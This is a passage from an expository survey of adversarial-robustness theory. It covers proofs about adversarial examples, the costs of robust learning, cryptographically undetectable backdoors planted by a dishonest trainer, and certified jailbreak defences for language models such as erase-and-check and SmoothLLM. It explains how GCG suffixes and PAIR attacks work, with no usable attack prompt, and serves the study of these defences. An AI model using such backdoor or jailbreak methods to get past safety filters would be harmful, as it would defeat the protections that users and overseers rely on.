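The proof for convolutional networks came later, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025), which uses a symmetry argument. Rotating Gaussian weights does not change their distribution, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing a new random network. Concentration of measure, applied to the set of all rotations, then implies that a small rotation is usually enough to change the sign of the output. The Gaussian assumption is true here because the programmer draws the weights from that distribution.

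The proof does not show how to find the adversarial example. Its bound also shrinks as the number of channels (values at each position) grows. A colour photograph has only three channels, far too few for the bound to be useful.

The 2026 paper gives a bound that shrinks with the total number of input values, and proves that one gradient step finds the adversarial example with probability at least 95%. The idea is easiest to follow for many tiny steps. With high probability, three things are true of a random network:

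1. Its output at x is at most a in size.
2. Its gradient at x has length at least C.
3. The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within distance 2a/C of x.

The gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3 in this neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. The second and third conditions exclude the flat regions and sudden bends that can make a gradient attack fail.

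This theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although the paper conjectures that the result extends to it. The number of layers must be fixed, and the number of channels cannot grow much from one layer to the next. Every layer, including the input, must have at least a constant multiple of log n channels, where n is the number of positions, so an image's three colour channels may not be enough.

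A trained network is even further from these conditions. A random network has learned nothing, so an "adversarial example" for it is just an input that changes an arbitrary answer. Training can remove the weakness, as it has in the certified networks for CIFAR-10. The theorems explain why networks are fragile before training, but not why they remain fragile after ordinary training.

### Networks trained by gradient methods

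In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that in some settings this training produces a network that small ℓ2 changes to the input can fool, even though a robust network of the same type would fit the training data equally well. The cause is a known tendency of gradient methods to maximise the margin relative to the size of the weights.

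A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. It has 100 training examples in 3,072 dimensions, each of length √3072 and at right angles to all the others, with labels +1 and −1. The linear classifier with the largest margin has weights proportional to the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. Its decision boundary is at a distance of √(3072/100), or about 5.5, from every example. An attacker who moves against the weights takes a small step along each of the 100 examples, and the effects of these steps on the classifier's score add up.

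A network with one ReLU per example can be much more robust. If each unit activates only when the input is similar enough to its own example, the network tolerates any change shorter than √3072/2, or about 28. But it needs larger weights to give the same margin, and gradient training tends not to produce large weights.

This theorem is closer to practice than the ones about random weights because the network has learned its task. But it covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that the training examples are almost at right angles to one another, which photographs are not. It describes ordinary training, so it does not predict how robust a network will be after adversarial training. Daniely lists one other result showing that adversarial examples exist for trained networks, by Melamed and colleagues, which also concerns networks with one hidden layer.

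### Explanations that rest on experiments

For large trained networks, the explanations of adversarial examples come from experiments. Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain faint patterns that predict the class but go unnoticed by people. A network trained only for accuracy uses these non-robust features, and an attacker can change them without visibly altering the image.

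The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used deliberately wrong labels. The researchers slightly altered a photograph, say of a dog, so that a trained network called it a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified unaltered test photographs much better than chance. The only useful connection between the training images and their labels was in the small alterations, so these must have carried real information about the classes.

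The experiment shows that some adversarial changes contain useful patterns, but not that all of them do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains the same result by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Few features are active on ordinary inputs, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

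Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, but it made the networks more robust than the drop in superposition alone would explain.

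Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a realistic network. For the image classifier ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a network's internal activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed adversarially trained networks more accurately, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less superposition. They know of no other explanation, but adversarial training may instead make a network discard detail, which would leave less to reconstruct. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while images from the weaker fast gradient sign method activated almost the same number.

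Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They estimate its dimension from the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of sample images in different directions:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This measure equals 3 if the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others. For CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, it is about 10, and another method gives about 20. For the images that a standard network confidently assigned to a class, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Most of these images look like noise to people.

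Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set filling so many dimensions must be close to every image. In their simplified model, the missing dimensions add (3072 − d)/6 to the expected squared distance between a random image and a set of dimension d. The addition is 509 for a 20-dimensional set and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In a comparison of 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust network's set had about 250 dimensions.

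Part of this correlation may come from the method. To find sample images, the researchers start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. A fragile network needs only a tiny change, so its samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. The measured dimension would then be high because the network is fragile. The 90% threshold may also matter, since robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident on photographs they classify correctly. None of the networks was trained specifically to have a lower dimension, so the study does not show that reducing it would make a network robust.

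Salvatore and colleagues also object that non-robust features cannot explain why the whole set is smaller for robust networks. That objection seems weak, because a network that stops responding to faint patterns would presumably also stop giving confident answers on many noise-like images. The three accounts may describe the same weakness in different ways.

### Which parts are proved

No theorem shows that adversarial examples are unavoidable for real image classifiers at the usual radii. The certificates from earlier sections prove that they are avoidable for at least 35% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 and for 66% at 2/255, though the two figures come from different networks. Complete robustness at 8/255 may be impossible, because a perturbation of that size may change the true class of some images.

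Under the stated conditions, theorems show that untrained networks are fragile and that gradient training tends to miss robust solutions in some networks with one hidden layer. Researchers still rely on experiments to study why deep networks trained on photographs remain fragile. Even where a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more data, parameters or computation than is practical, and separate theorems address those requirements.

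## What do theorems say about the cost of learning a robust classifier?

A robust classifier may need more data, parameters and computation than an ordinary one, and it may be less accurate on unattacked inputs. Researchers have proved that each of these drawbacks occurs in some setting, though most of the settings are far simpler than a set of photographs.

### One example or many

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of random inputs. Inputs in one class are a fixed vector θ plus Gaussian noise, inputs in the other are −θ plus noise, and the learner does not know θ. They proved that one labelled example can be enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error, but that the number of examples needed for robust classification grows with the dimension.

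Suppose inputs have 3,072 values, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7. The learner uses one example of the θ class as the weights of a linear classifier. The noise is usually larger than the signal in a single value, but it mostly cancels out over all 3,072. For a new input of the same class, the score averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 800, so it is almost always positive.

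An attacker who may change each input value by up to 0.5 can lower that score by half the ℓ1 norm of the weights, or about 4,700, which makes roughly 98% of the answers wrong. The attack works because the weights are mostly noise from the training example. If the weights were θ itself, the same attack would lower the score by only 1,536 and almost always fail. Averaging 14 examples removes enough noise to make the learned classifier nearly as robust as one that uses θ.

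In general, Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to d^(1/4), where d is the dimension. Averaging then needs about ε²√d examples, and every learning algorithm needs at least about ε²√d / log d, up to constant factors. For the lower bound, let z be the learner's best estimate of θ. With too few examples, every entry of z is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract z from each input of one class and add it to each input of the other. Given the training examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

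The theorem describes how the number of training examples needed for robust learning grows with dimension, but it gives little information about any particular dimension. With the numbers in the example, the lower bound is too weak to rule out a better algorithm that learns a robust classifier from one example.

The number of examples needed for robust learning also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues considered a second model in which every value is 1 or −1. A classifier that rounds each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robust learning. Linear classifiers, which cannot round, still need many examples. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a rounding layer at the front of an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it made no significant difference.

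Experiments on real images are consistent with the theorem. When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of a dataset of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, accuracy on clean images levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all the training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. The later CIFAR-10 record, which relied on 300 million synthetic images, is also consistent with the theorem.

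Much of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and instability, which is how often an attack changes the model's answer. Instability can be measured without labels, and training on unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that extra data can widen the performance gap between robust and ordinary models.

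### Guarantees for every distribution

Learning theorists often ask how many examples are enough whatever the distribution of the data. The answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of classifiers the learner has to compete with. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in the plane it is 3, because they can label some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen.

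In ordinary learning, it is enough to pick the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that the robust version of this rule can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. In the simplest form of their construction, every classifier labels the original inputs correctly but mislabels points near some of them, and no two classifiers mislabel the same point. The learner can see only the mistakes near its training examples. If it has to choose a classifier from the class, it may therefore choose one that makes many mistakes near other inputs, even though another classifier in the class makes none near the inputs that actually occur.

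A majority vote of three different classifiers solves this problem, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. The vote is not itself in the class, and a learner allowed to output such a classifier is called improper. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can always learn robustly when the VC dimension is finite, but their bound on the number of examples needed could grow exponentially with that dimension.

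Two papers removed this exponential cost in 2026: Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and, a month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. If some member of a class with VC dimension k is perfectly robust, a learner can reach a robust error of at most η, with probability 1 − δ, from about

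(k + log(1/δ)) / η

examples, apart from a constant factor. Ordinary learning has the same bound, and the result holds for any set of changes the attacker may make.

Both proofs use bagging. The learner trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data, minimising the robust error on each subset, and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri include each example in a subset with probability one half. To bound the error, they leave out one example and ask whether an attack on it can fool the vote. If so, at least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong at the attacked point, while every classifier trained with it is right there. A classifier's mistakes therefore reveal which examples it has not seen. A class with a small VC dimension allows too few patterns of mistakes to reveal much, and a counting argument shows that attacks can succeed on at most 60k of the left-out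 examples, however many there are.

Reducing the amount of data needed can greatly increase the number of training runs. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner needs at least 2^(k+1) − 1 runs no matter how much data it has, or 2,047 for k = 10. Linear classifiers need far fewer, in proportion to k. The theorems also assume that each run finds the lowest possible robust error on its data, but adversarial training of a deep network only approximates this.

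These results are compatible with those of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers on inputs of 3,072 values have a VC dimension of about 3,000, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution takes thousands of examples, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian data can be learned from very few examples when nobody attacks. Robust learning on the same data needs more, but still fewer than the general guarantee requires.

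### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes a large model. They assume that labels are partly random, so that even the best predictor has some average squared error, called the noise level. A model can get below the noise level on its training data only by memorising some of the randomness. If a model with p parameters does this on n examples with d values each, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

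√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise level it gets.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, each with d = 3,072 dimensions, so nd is about 154 million. A model with p = 50,000 parameters, one per image, may be able to fit the labels, but the formula √(nd/p) gives a Lipschitz constant of about 55 for inputs scaled to a length of about 1. Reducing the constant to 1 takes about 154 million parameters.

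The formula comes from a counting argument, shown here for labels that are coin flips of +1 and −1. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration of measure under which a function with Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. At least one of two sets, the inputs where the function is near +1 and the inputs where it is near −1, therefore has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). Both labels are common in the data, so a function fixed before the data is drawn fits all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of moderate size can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L², so L has to be at least about √(nd/p).

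A large model isn't necessarily robust, and even one that fits its training data robustly can be useless on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that stores every training input and places a smooth bump around it, with a height equal to the input's label. This function uses n(d + 1) numbers, fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant, but under their assumptions it outputs zero on almost every new input.

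The law also does not imply that a small network has an adversarial example near any given image, because the Lipschitz constant is the network's steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from that image. The law concerns ℓ2 distance, though Bubeck and Sellke expect a version for ℓ∞. It does not apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke note that other researchers have found early stopping to help in adversarial training.

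Isoperimetry is the most doubtful assumption for photographs, since searches for hard-to-reach error regions found little concentration in CIFAR-10. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues of order n^(1/d) for any bounded data. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the law becomes nearly trivial without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) shows that a weaker form of concentration is enough if the model also meets a condition on its capacity. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement of about nd parameters for classifiers.

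Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, whose robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If all 784 pixels count as dimensions, nd is 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke argued that digits vary in far fewer ways, and an effective dimension between 15 and 150 lowers nd to roughly 1 to 10 million. By similar reasoning, they suggested that robust ImageNet models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They call the comparison highly speculative, and it is a weak test of the law because there is so much freedom in choosing the dimension.

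### Networks with unlimited weights

The proof assumes that the parameters are moderate in size, because otherwise nobody can count the functions a model represents. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that the law holds for two-layer networks without this restriction. A two-layer network with m neurons has about md parameters, so the bound becomes √(n/m), which means a smooth fit takes about one neuron per training example.

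*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proves this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, provided the inputs are Gaussian or spread evenly over a sphere. Shmalo counts the functions instead of the weights. Each ReLU adds a kink, which is a change in the function's slope along a flat boundary. Two units with huge weights can cancel if their kinks lie on the same boundary, but then a single unit with a small weight could replace them. Kinks on different boundaries cannot cancel, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot change its slope by more than 2L at any of them. Every smooth function that such a network computes can therefore be written with bounded weights, so the earlier counting argument applies.

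The bound is nearly the best possible for large networks. Shmalo constructed a ReLU network with two neurons per example that fits every label with a Lipschitz constant below 5 if the examples are far enough apart. Researchers don't yet know whether the logarithmic factor is necessary, or whether the law holds for smooth activations at most network widths.

The law fails for three-layer networks with unbounded weights. Bubeck and Sellke constructed such networks that fit noisy data with a Lipschitz constant far below √(nd/p). The parameter count doesn't limit how much these networks can memorize, because a single weight with enough digits can encode any number of labels. Practical networks store each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so the counterexample is more a limit on what can be proved than a way to build small robust models.

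### Does robustness cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that in a simple setting, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a numerical version. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1.

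Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but together they determine the label almost perfectly. For d = 3,072, their means are 0.18 from zero, so an attacker who may change each value by 0.36 can give all of them the same distribution they would have under the opposite label. The attacker cannot reverse the strong feature, because that takes a change of 2. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 90% accurate with or without the attack.

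No classifier can do much better on both clean and robust accuracy. Suppose the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1. On clean data, the label is almost certainly −1 and the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, the same input is nine times as likely to come from the +1 class. Either answer therefore improves accuracy in one situation and reduces it in the other, and it follows from the probabilities that a classifier's robust accuracy is at most nine times its clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 9% robust accuracy. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) notes that the trade-off in such examples remains even with infinite samples and optimal classifiers.

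*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that classifiers of real images need not trade accuracy for robustness, because images of different classes in the standard datasets are well separated. If any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give every point within ε of an image that image's label, and it will be both accurate and robust on the whole dataset. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to current training methods and recommends combining smoothness with better generalisation.

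However, the separation measurements show only that the dataset's own images do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, not whether images outside it do. Random examples from the model with one strong feature are also far apart. With 3,072 Gaussian features, any two examples almost certainly differ by much more than 0.72 in at least one feature. A finite sample from this model would therefore pass the separation test, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new data.

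*VanillaBench* measures the loss of accuracy in practice by comparing the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The gaps in the table are averages in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design | Gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
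| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 29.47 |

Comparing robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture is fairer than comparing them with the best ordinary models, which also have better architectures. But for about half the models, no accuracy had been published for the exact architecture, so *VanillaBench* used the accuracy of a related one. If only exact matches are counted, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 13.96 points, based on just ten models, and the CIFAR-10 gap under ℓ∞ rises slightly to 7.92.

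Too little data or imperfect training would also produce the gaps, so they do not show that a trade-off is unavoidable. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 87.14% in 2018 to 91.42% in 2024, so at least part of the early loss of accuracy was avoidable.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even with enough data and a large enough model, finding the robust classifier may take too much computing time. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task on which a simple linear classifier is accurate and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the robust one. Statistical-query algorithms use averages over the data instead of individual examples. Many common learning methods work this way, but not all possible methods do.

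Public-key encryption gives a simpler example of the same kind. Let the first value of each input be 0.1 or −0.1, depending on the label, and let the remaining values be an encryption of the label, written as 1s and −1s. Anyone can learn to read the first value. An attacker who may change each value by up to 0.2 can set the first value to zero but cannot damage the encrypted part, because rounding restores it. Someone with the decryption key can therefore classify every attacked input correctly. An efficient learner without the key cannot do better than guessing under attack, because doing so would break the encryption.

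Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs contains a hidden problem of this kind. The hardness of learning is separate from the NP-completeness of verification, which concerns checking an already trained network.

### Backdoors that no query can find

Cryptography can also make testing ineffective. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone can check.

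The trainer of a CIFAR-10 classifier could add a component that reads the last binary digit of 512 of the image's 3,072 colour values and checks whether these digits form a valid signature of the rest of the image. If they do, the classifier gives a wrong answer. Otherwise it answers as before. Anyone who holds the signing key can sign any image by changing at most 512 values by one step each, well within the usual radius of 8/255. Every image therefore has an adversarial example, and the classifier's true robust accuracy is zero.

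A tester who can only send queries will get the same answers from the altered classifier as from the original unless a query happens to contain a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can find such a query, because that would require forging a signature. More queries or a cleverer search will not help, as long as the computation remains feasible. If the original classifier has 70% robust accuracy under a black-box attack, the altered one will almost certainly have 70% too. Black-box tests can still expose ordinary weaknesses, but passing them cannot establish that an untrusted model is robust.

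An evaluator who has the weights may be able to see the added component in the network, and a sound verifier would not certify any image. But Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that an efficient tester cannot detect even with the weights and the training data. The trainer plants these in models built on random features by tampering with the random numbers used in training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports backdoors that no test could detect even with unlimited computing power.

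All these constructions need a dishonest trainer, so they are not evidence that honestly trained networks contain such backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a similar distinction between backdoors planted by altering a model or its random numbers and those that come from corrupted training data. It also cites a 2025 defence by Goldwasser and colleagues that removes backdoors without needing to detect them.

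## What can be proved about attacks on language models?

A robustness certificate for an image classifier covers every input in a norm ball, but prompts have no natural equivalent of that ball. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gaussian noise makes no sense for tokens, because nothing lies halfway between two of them. The smoothing theorem for images therefore does not apply. Researchers can count changed tokens instead, but a small count does not mean a small change in meaning. For example, changing "defuse" to "build" in "How do I defuse a bomb?" turns the question into a request for bomb-making instructions.

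Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note that someone who wants forbidden output does not mind if the prompt looks strange, and that the added text can be longer than the request.

"Harmful" has no formal definition either. A certificate for an image only has to show that the label stays the same. Whether a reply is harmful is often a matter of opinion, so Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, assume a function that returns 1 for an objectionable reply and 0 for any other. In experiments, researchers replace this function with a search for a fixed phrase, a second language model or human judges. These substitutes make mistakes. Robey and colleagues found that several automatic judges counted a reply as a successful jailbreak when it only described the question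 as a series of unrelated words.

Current language models are also far too large for the verifiers described earlier, so most proofs so far concern filters, voting schemes and other programs placed around a model.

### Erasing the end of a prompt

Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter, a program that labels text as harmful or safe. The defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

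Suppose an attacker takes a 15-token request that the filter recognises as harmful and appends 20 tokens that make the whole prompt look safe. With d = 20, the defence makes 21 checks, one of the full prompt and one for each number of removed tokens from 1 to 20. The last check is of the original request alone, which the filter flags. The 21 checks cover all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ suffixes of this length that are possible with a 32,000-token vocabulary, but the guarantee does not extend to a suffix of 21 tokens.

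The theorem guarantees that, for every suffix of at most d tokens, erase-and-check detects at least as large a share of harmful prompts as the filter detects when the prompts are unaltered. It assumes nothing about the attacker's method or knowledge, or about the language model behind the filter. Researchers can therefore measure the certified detection rate on unaltered prompts, without running any attack. Kumar and colleagues measured it on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. With the language model Llama 2 prompted to act as the filter, they detected 92% of the requests. A much smaller classifier, DistilBERT, detected all 120 requests that they had kept out of its training data.

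Erase-and-check rejects a safe prompt if even one of its checks raises a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts, independently each time, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. In tests, the defence accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was incomplete. However, their safe prompts were easy to recognise as safe, because they were short questions written by ChatGPT on topics such as solar energy and Halloween. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) later found that erase-and-check cut the accuracy of Vicuna, an open language model, from 38.1% to 19.3% on a test of following instructions.

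Rejecting a prompt after one alarm works better here than the majority vote used for images. Kumar and colleagues proved that the same procedure could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens if it required a majority of alarms. The single-alarm rule is reasonable because attackers want harmful prompts to look safe and rarely want safe prompts to look harmful.

The method also covers tokens added elsewhere, but the number of checks grows quickly. The table gives this number for a 35-token prompt with d = 20.

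| What the attacker may add | Checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 511 |
| Up to 20 separate tokens anywhere | About 29 billion |

For separate tokens, Kumar and colleagues tested only up to d = 6, which took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt on one GPU. For suffixes, they also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in their tests, but it has no certificate because it may skip the one version that contains only the original request.

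In all three cases, the certificate covers only attackers who leave the original request intact, not those who reword it, translate it or spread it over several messages. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, say such certificates guarantee nothing when the attack does not rely on a short added passage. The 92% is also an average over AdvBench's blunt requests, such as one for a tutorial on making a bomb. A real attacker can look for wording that the filter misses even without a suffix.

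### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues, makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a share of the characters in each. It runs the language model on every copy, judges whether each reply is harmful, and returns one of the replies that agree with the majority. Robey and colleagues got the idea from GCG, an attack that uses gradients to build a suffix that usually looks like gibberish. They noticed that changing a few characters in such a suffix usually stops it from working.

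Their certificate turns this observation into the assumption that the suffix is k-unstable, which means that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and succeeds otherwise. The probability that the defence stops the attack can then be calculated. In their experiments with Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If the defence replaces 10% of the characters, or 16, about nine fall in the suffix on average. For k = 8, a single copy then stops the attack with probability about 0.78, and a vote over ten copies with probability about 0.99.

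Voting helps only if a single copy usually stops the attack. If each copy had a 0.4 probability of stopping it, a vote over ten copies would stop it only 37% of the time, less often than one copy alone.

The calculation is correct, but SmoothLLM's theorem covers only attacks that small changes would defeat, whereas an image certificate covers a fixed set of inputs. Robey and colleagues call the assumption that small changes defeat an attack a simplifying one, and nothing prevents an attacker from finding an attack that survives them. For a jailbreak in fluent language, k may be larger than the number of characters the defence changes, and the formula then gives the defence a zero probability of success. The evidence that SmoothLLM works comes from experiments, in which it reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%.

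Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether real attacks are k-unstable. They used GCG and PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. The success rate fell quickly as they changed more characters, but it did not reach zero. One of their fitted curves for GCG on Llama 2 is

success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

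so about 1.3% of attacks would survive any number of changes.

They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters in the suffix have changed. At k = 6, the success rate on the curve is 4.4%, which allows ε = 0.05. They calculate that about ten copies are then typically enough to give at least a 95% chance of stopping an attack.

This assumption is more realistic, but ε still comes from attacks that researchers have already tried. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curve may not hold for other attacks or models. The curve is also an average over many suffixes, while the theorem needs a limit for each one. If 5% of suffixes survived almost every change and the rest survived none, the average success rate would be about 5%, but more copies would not help against the suffixes that survive.

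### A "guaranteed" defence

Lin and colleagues add a repair step to SmoothLLM. After damaging each copy, their defence turns it back into normal text, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. This keeps the model more useful on ordinary requests. Their theorem says that a majority of N copies leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to one with probability at least

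1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

For N = 10 and ε = 0.05, the bound implies that each copy must refuse with probability of about 0.89. The paper calls the bound tight, but a direct calculation shows that 0.70 is enough.

The theorem holds for any majority vote, but it does not show that any particular attack meets the condition. If an attack does meet it, the defence already stops that attack most of the time with a single copy.

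To calculate how much to damage the prompt, Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal probability rises at least in proportion to the damage. They call the rate of this rise a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a function can change, so it cannot guarantee that refusals increase at all. The paper's guarantee therefore covers the arithmetic of the vote but not protection against jailbreaks. In their own tests, up to 38% of attacks succeeded against the best version of the defence.

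### A "deterministic" certificate

Cheng and colleagues propose a defence that shows the model a random selection of the tokens in the user's text, repeats this many times, and takes a vote on whether to refuse. The developer's instructions always stay visible. Cheng and colleagues also train the model to work with incomplete text.

This approach can produce a real certificate for a fixed set of prompts. Suppose the user's text has n tokens, the model sees k of them, and an attacker replaces r. The probability that the selection misses every replaced token is

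ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. In that case the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack, so its answer is the same. The attacker can therefore move at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes from the leading answer to the other one. If their shares of the vote are p_A and p_B, the leading answer is safe when

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

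The paper's proof leads to this condition, but its theorem states a weaker one, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ. The difference matters at the recommended setting, where the model sees 70% of the tokens and ρ is 0.3 for one replaced token. The stated theorem then requires a lead of more than 0.4, while the proof requires more than 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1.

A counterexample shows that the stated theorem is false. Suppose a model refuses a request unless it sees a certain trigger word. Without the trigger it always refuses, so refusal leads by 1 and the theorem certifies the prompt. But an attacker who replaces one token with the trigger gets it into 70% of the selections, so the majority now complies.

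Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG at this setting. Even the incorrect condition could certify at most seven tokens with their 100,000 samples, because that is too few to establish a lead close enough to 1 for a larger radius.

The correct condition requires ρ to be above one half, so the model must receive less than half of the user's text. If it receives 10%, a certificate could cover up to six replaced tokens. But at that setting, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 34.2%, compared with 67.9% when it received 70%.

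The proof also covers only replaced tokens, so it does not apply to an added suffix, although the paper's threat model includes insertions and deletions. The certificate relies on random samples, as smoothing for images does, and holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

### Limits on filtering

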